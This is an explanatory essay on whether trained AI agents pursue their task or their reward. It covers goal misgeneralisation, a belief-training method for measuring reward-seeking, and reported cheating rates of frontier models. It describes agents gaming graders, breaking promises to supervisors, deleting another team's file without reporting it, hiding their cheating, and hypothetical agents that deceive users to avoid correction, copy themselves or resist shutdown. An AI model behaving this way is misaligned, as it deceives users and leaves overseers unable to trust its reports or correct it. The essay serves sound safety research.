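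Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either produces a Markov reward for a task or reports that none exists, but Alice has to supply a full description of the environment and of the policies or histories she prefers. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so she needs to know where Bob will be working.

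Bowling and colleagues' algorithm builds the reward from a person's preferences alone. It sorts short histories by asking the person which of two is better, then looks for gambles the person finds exactly as good as each history. Suppose the Spanish learner and her assistant each had only 1,000 possible messages. There would be a million pairs of messages and about two million short histories. Sorting them would take roughly 40 million comparisons. At five seconds each, the learner would need more than six years of answering day and night.

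She would also need an answer every time. She has never been to a family dinner in Spanish, so she may not yet know whether she would rather understand her father-in-law's jokes or tell her own.

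## Do trained agents pursue the task or the reward, and can errors be fixed later?

Even if a reward ranked every possible Spanish course exactly as the learner would, training an assistant on it would not determine what the assistant ends up trying to do. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and quite different aims can produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

Suppose a model judge marks every lesson, and after long training the assistant reliably earns high marks. It may be pursuing the task, which is to get her ready for dinner in Seville. It may be pursuing the marks, and teaching well only because the judge rewards good teaching. Or it may be pursuing something that happened to accompany high marks during training, such as keeping her talking for as long as possible. Saying that an agent "pursues" one of these is a prediction about what it would do if circumstances changed,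 not a claim about whether it has feelings.

| What changes | Pursues her Spanish | Pursues the marks | Pursues long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge starts to reward flattery | Teaches as before | Flatters her | Keeps her talking |
| The judge is gone | Teaches as before | Hard to predict | Keeps her talking |
| She needs a quiet evening with a grammar book | Recommends the book | Recommends it if the judge would approve | Keeps her talking |

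If none of these changes happened during training, all three assistants received the same scores, so the training procedure had no basis for selecting one over another.

### Reward as reinforcement

It seems natural that an agent trained on reward should come to want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this does not follow. His argument starts from what training does with the reward. In the simplest methods, the update after an action is

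Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α for the size of a training step and A for how much better the outcome was than expected. The last term is the change that would make action a more likely in state s. The reward enters only through A, where it sets how hard training pushes and in which direction. The agent itself need never observe it.

An update therefore tends to strengthen whatever in the network led to the action. If the assistant corrected a past-tense mistake because it noticed the mistake, a high mark makes it more likely to notice and correct the next one. The thought "this will please the judge" grows stronger only if something like it was already helping to produce the assistant's behaviour. On this account, an agent can collect a lot of reward without having any concept of reward.

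Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of the many people who refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would feel rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics change their own rewards to suit what they want by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

Turner's argument shows that reward need not become the goal, but not that it won't. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that working out what the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) will reward is a strategy that increases reward on almost every task. If training covers a thousand kinds of task, perhaps only one will strengthen a habit of correcting the past tense, but all of them can strengthen a habit of considering how the answer will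 be marked. Language models are also trained on text about exams and AI training before they receive their first reward, so they already have the idea of a grader, which later training can strengthen.

Agents that plan ahead may also be closer to pursuing reward than Turner's account suggests. AlphaZero's search favours positions with a high estimated value, and training moves that estimate towards the result of the game. Byrnes expects such an agent's value function to match its reward in familiar situations and differ from it in unfamiliar ones, as in the person who refuses the drug. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which aim an agent ends up with, and the answer may differ between models.

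### A coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiment on this question, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, and rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent tended to run to the end of the level without collecting it.

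This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained with a correct reward learns a goal that differs from the intended one in new situations. The boat that circled in a lagoon had a different problem, because its score was a poor measure of good racing. Here the reward was correct and the agent was still good at running and jumping, but it had learned to go right. Højmark and colleagues compare it to a 2018 program for spotting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray, because the hospital happened to predict the diagnosis.

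The usual remedy is to add training examples in which the two goals require different behaviour, which designers can do only if they have thought of the difference. If designers moved the coin in one level out of ten, an agent that always ran right could miss up to a tenth of the rewards, and training would start to favour agents that looked for the coin.

This remedy fails for an agent that pursues the grader's approval. Designers can move the coin away from the end of the level, but they cannot build a training task in which the grader's verdict differs from the reward, because the verdict is the reward. An agent that guesses the verdict correctly earns full reward on every new example. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect this kind of misdirected goal to be unusually hard to train away.

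### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden goals, published a study that included a way to measure reward-seeking. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does.

Some models state such beliefs openly. In an example from the shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4. Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well either, because a capable model may suspect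 a test. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training instead:

1. They generate about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, style guides and staff memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. In one such world the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops.
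2. They train a copy of the model to predict these documents. The documents describe what each party prefers and avoid describing how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. They train a second copy on the reverse, with the grader preferring loops and users preferring comprehensions.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

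The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate(grader wants it, users don't) − rate(users want it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's wishes over the other party's. The test can show this only if the two parties' wishes conflict. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and complied. Similarly, a shift towards the grader's taste could have come from a model that aimed to please users and assumed they shared that taste.

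Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of training, known as *checkpoints*. These came from a training run aimed at capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and smaller and less consistent on the other two.

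A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. These are the shares of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
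| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify reports for a regulator, showed the same pattern.

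To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party, and tested whether the gap pointed to the right one. It did for the versions that favoured the grader and the leadership. For the version that favoured users, the gap pointed to users on short programming problems but slightly towards the grader on the other three tests. Højmark and colleagues think this version had learned its preference less firmly. The gap was also much larger for a copy of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat, averaging 86 points on comprehensions, against 33 for the ordinary model.

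This is the best evidence so far that training on results can produce the outcome that Turner called avoidable. But it comes from one training run of an old model, and from copies that never had the safety training that released models get. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining, because both would follow the grader as long as it was monitoring them.

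### What learning to cheat does to other behaviour

In work published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat in one setting also misbehaves in others. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's own training, where those tricks worked. They used six tests to measure other kinds of misbehaviour.

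Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six tests. The researchers also ran the same training with cheating discouraged, to separate the effect of cheating from that of extra programming practice. A flawed check in a programming exercise can therefore affect a model's behaviour far beyond programming.

Højmark and colleagues attribute such results to the model treating the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. One partial remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. A model that passes a faulty test by a trick is then following its instructions, so training no longer rewards it for violating them. Højmark and colleagues warn that this can still carry over to other behaviour in unwanted ways.

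Agents have shown interest in the grader outside such experiments too. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR found that agents' main goal in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be learning how they were being scored.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents from different developers cheat. It scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

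*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

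Gray Swan's tracker lists the result for Gemini 4 Neon, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the other results below.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
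| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they show that training capable agents does not inevitably lead to the higher rates.

It is harder to say how far cheating has fallen over time. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave five models 475 runs each on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly more often than the older GPT-5.5, at 12.6% against 11.4%. These tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% can't be compared with the 0.8% that a later OpenAI model scored on Gray Swan's. In September, *The State of Reward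 Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that models were cheating on tests more often and that more capable ones did so in more sophisticated ways. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after that review and may have reversed the trend. A firmer answer would require running the same private scenarios on each developer's older and newer models.

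### Satisfying the sensors

All of this concerns language models, which learn from human text before they learn from reward. Byrnes's argument is mainly about the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton want to build, which would learn mostly from its own experience.

He uses their example of a user who types "improve my fitness" and gets a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or increase sleep by drugging the user. A very capable agent could force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, and prevent anyone from switching it off. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results over five years could bribe the examiner, or steal money and make copies of itself in case they proved useful. The reward doesn't rule out any of these options, though a human trainer would dismiss them immediately.

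Silver and Sutton reply that signs of human distress would lead to a revised reward in time. Silver also discusses this idea in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, where he says that he does not claim to have the answers and that it needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that if signs of distress affect the reward, the agent can also score well by suppressing those signs. It could frighten people into giving good feedback, or alter them so that they show happiness whatever happens.

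Byrnes thinks the two-level scheme, in which user feedback adjusts the reward, fails for the same reason. If the upper level sets weights on 100 different signals, it can choose from an enormous range of reward functions, which he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". But a clever way of choosing doesn't help if every one of those functions would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible.

The weak point is the claim that every combination is that dangerous. Byrnes supports it with examples and a challenge to write a reward that he cannot find a way to exploit. Skalse and colleagues' proof that nearly every proxy is hackable gives him some support, but their definition of hackable covers trivial losses as well as disasters. How bad the best combination would be depends on how much the agent can do. If an agent can only send messages to a Spanish learner, the worst outcome is probably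 a bad course and some manipulation.

### When correction stops working

Developers already correct exploited rewards by trial and error. They switch off an agent that misbehaves, change its reward or training environment, and train it again. Byrnes accepts that this cycle works well and expects it to remain effective and profitable for some time. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle.

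With the Spanish assistant, drills led to a quiz score of 90 and conversation led to 70. Suppose the assistant has come to pursue quiz scores, and its developers will make it switch to conversation if the learner complains after a month. It could drill her openly, or it could drill her for only part of each lesson and spend the rest persuading her that the course is going well. The persuasion would lower her quiz score to 85 but prevent the complaint.

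| Plan | First month | Next five months | Six-month total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill openly | 90 | 70 a month | 440 |
| Drill and reassure her | 85 | 85 a month | 510 |

An assistant that looks one month ahead drills the student openly, and the developers correct it. An assistant that looks six months ahead reassures the student, so the developers see that she is satisfied and don't correct it. The developers follow the same procedure in both cases, but it works only on the short-sighted assistant, because that assistant doesn't take the procedure into account.

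Some mistakes also leave no time for correction. An agent that plans uses its value function to evaluate a plan before acting, and gets the reward only afterwards. This is soon enough for most bad plans, because the disappointing result changes the value function before the agent plans again. But if the agent copies itself to another computer or rewrites its own reward, there may be no later chance to correct it. Byrnes thinks failed attempts might give some warning first, but he expects developers to train away the visible symptoms and think they have fixed the problem.

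Current models show at least one ingredient of such planning. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour, though hiding a goal for months would require much more than that.

How much an agent is likely to resist a change to its reward depends on what it pursues. An assistant that wanted its student to succeed would have a reason to welcome a better reward, while one attached to quiz scores would have a reason to prevent the change, as in the example. An agent that pursues approval may accept a new reward at once, as the late o3 checkpoint did when it came to believe that the grader valued honesty. But it also has a motive to seize control of the grader if it can, and nobody knows what it would do without a grader.

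Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* builds on this difference. It suggests that developers who cannot rule out flawed rewards should try to decide in advance what kind of bad motive those rewards produce. Training would steer any reward hacking towards a harmless form of reward-seeking and away from motives such as a desire for long-term power. The idea is tentative, and even a harmless reward-seeker is a poor choice for work that nobody can check.

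Another way to limit the danger is to reward only short-term results. An agent trying to improve the user's fitness over the next hour gains little from a plan to take over the gym. Google DeepMind researchers have studied a related method, MONA, meant to stop agents from learning long plans that people do not understand. Byrnes finds it too restrictive because it also rules out useful long plans, which Silver and Sutton consider one of the main attractions of learning from experience.

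### How far the replies go

Silver's point about feedback is strongest if correction begins early. A weak agent cannot hide much, so years of small corrections might give it good aims before it can hide bad ones. Byrnes, however, thinks that without techniques nobody has invented yet, an agent of this kind will be indifferent to people by default, and that one which seems kind will almost certainly be pretending. In his view, an agent that learns to cooperate when it serves its own interests has no reason to continue when it doesn't. Goal misgeneralisation also makes it riskier to rely on early corrections, since the agent in the coin game seemed to have learned the right goal until somebody moved the coin.

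A different reply is that today's models are mostly decent because they learned from people. Byrnes largely agrees. Pretraining a language model on human text makes it more likely to write what people wrote, so it picks up human habits directly. If the model seems kind, he thinks that is some real evidence that it is kind. An agent that learns from experience has no such mechanism. It can learn from watching a queue that people who stand there get ice cream, but this does not make it want to queue or care whether the others get any.

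The reply therefore works well for current language models but poorly for Ineffable Intelligence, whose investors say it will use no human data. It applies less well to language models as developers add more reinforcement learning. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that training on results had already produced a small but growing amount of callous behaviour, and the rise in reward-seeking during o3's training fits his description.

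Both sides of this dispute expected the low cheating rates that Gray Swan's figures show for the latest models. The rates are good news about the models people use now, and they look like the strongest reply to Byrnes because they suggest that repeated correction is working. But in an exchange beneath his essay, Byrnes called o3's dishonesty a minor problem in its training, which he expected companies to fix very soon without any new ideas. His warning concerns more capable agents that depend far more on reinforcement learning.

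### Telling better aims from better guesses

The measured rate of cheating can fall because a model cares more about the task or because it has become better at guessing what graders punish. Developers have been fairly open about this difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider the evidence that the model recognises tests. After reviewing security incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment that serious.

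CyberScoop quotes the UK institute's finding that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Stating a conflict in the prompt can also give misleading results. When Højmark and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 a grader and users who wanted different things, it treated the contrast as a test in at least one case and wrote the code that users preferred.

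Changing models' beliefs through training would be more informative if developers did it with released models and compared successive versions. For example, two models might each cheat in 1% of ordinary runs. After training on documents that say the grader rewards finishing at any cost and the developers want honesty, one cheats in 3% of runs and the other in 60%. The first model's honesty barely depends on what it believes about the grader, while the second was behaving well because it expected honesty to be rewarded. If ordinary cheating falls between versions and the increase caused by the documents shrinks too, the models' aims have probably improved, but if that increase stays large or grows, the models have probably become better at guessing what the grader rewards.

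Evidence from inside the network could support either reading. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found patterns in Claude Fable 5 that track how exploitable its environment is. When the company suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. If the same intervention made a model that rarely cheats begin to cheat, that would show its good conduct had depended on representing a grader.

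Rates of cheating on real work would be more convincing than any laboratory figure, because the model has no reason to think the work is a test. They are also harder to collect, because someone has to detect the cheating without the model expecting it. A developer could closely inspect a random sample of finished jobs and compare the result with the rate in tests. At a rate of 0.8%, an inspector would need to examine 125 jobs on average to find one case, and several thousand to measure the rate well.

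None of these tests directly addresses Byrnes's claim that correction will stop working. To test that, researchers could train a model to pursue a slightly wrong goal, let it learn how its developers look for and retrain models with such goals, and see whether it conceals the goal. Repeating this with increasingly capable models would show whether concealment becomes more common. If it didn't, even in agents that plan over months, Byrnes's argument would be much weaker. The result would be stronger evidence if some of those agents had learned without human text, since those worry him most.
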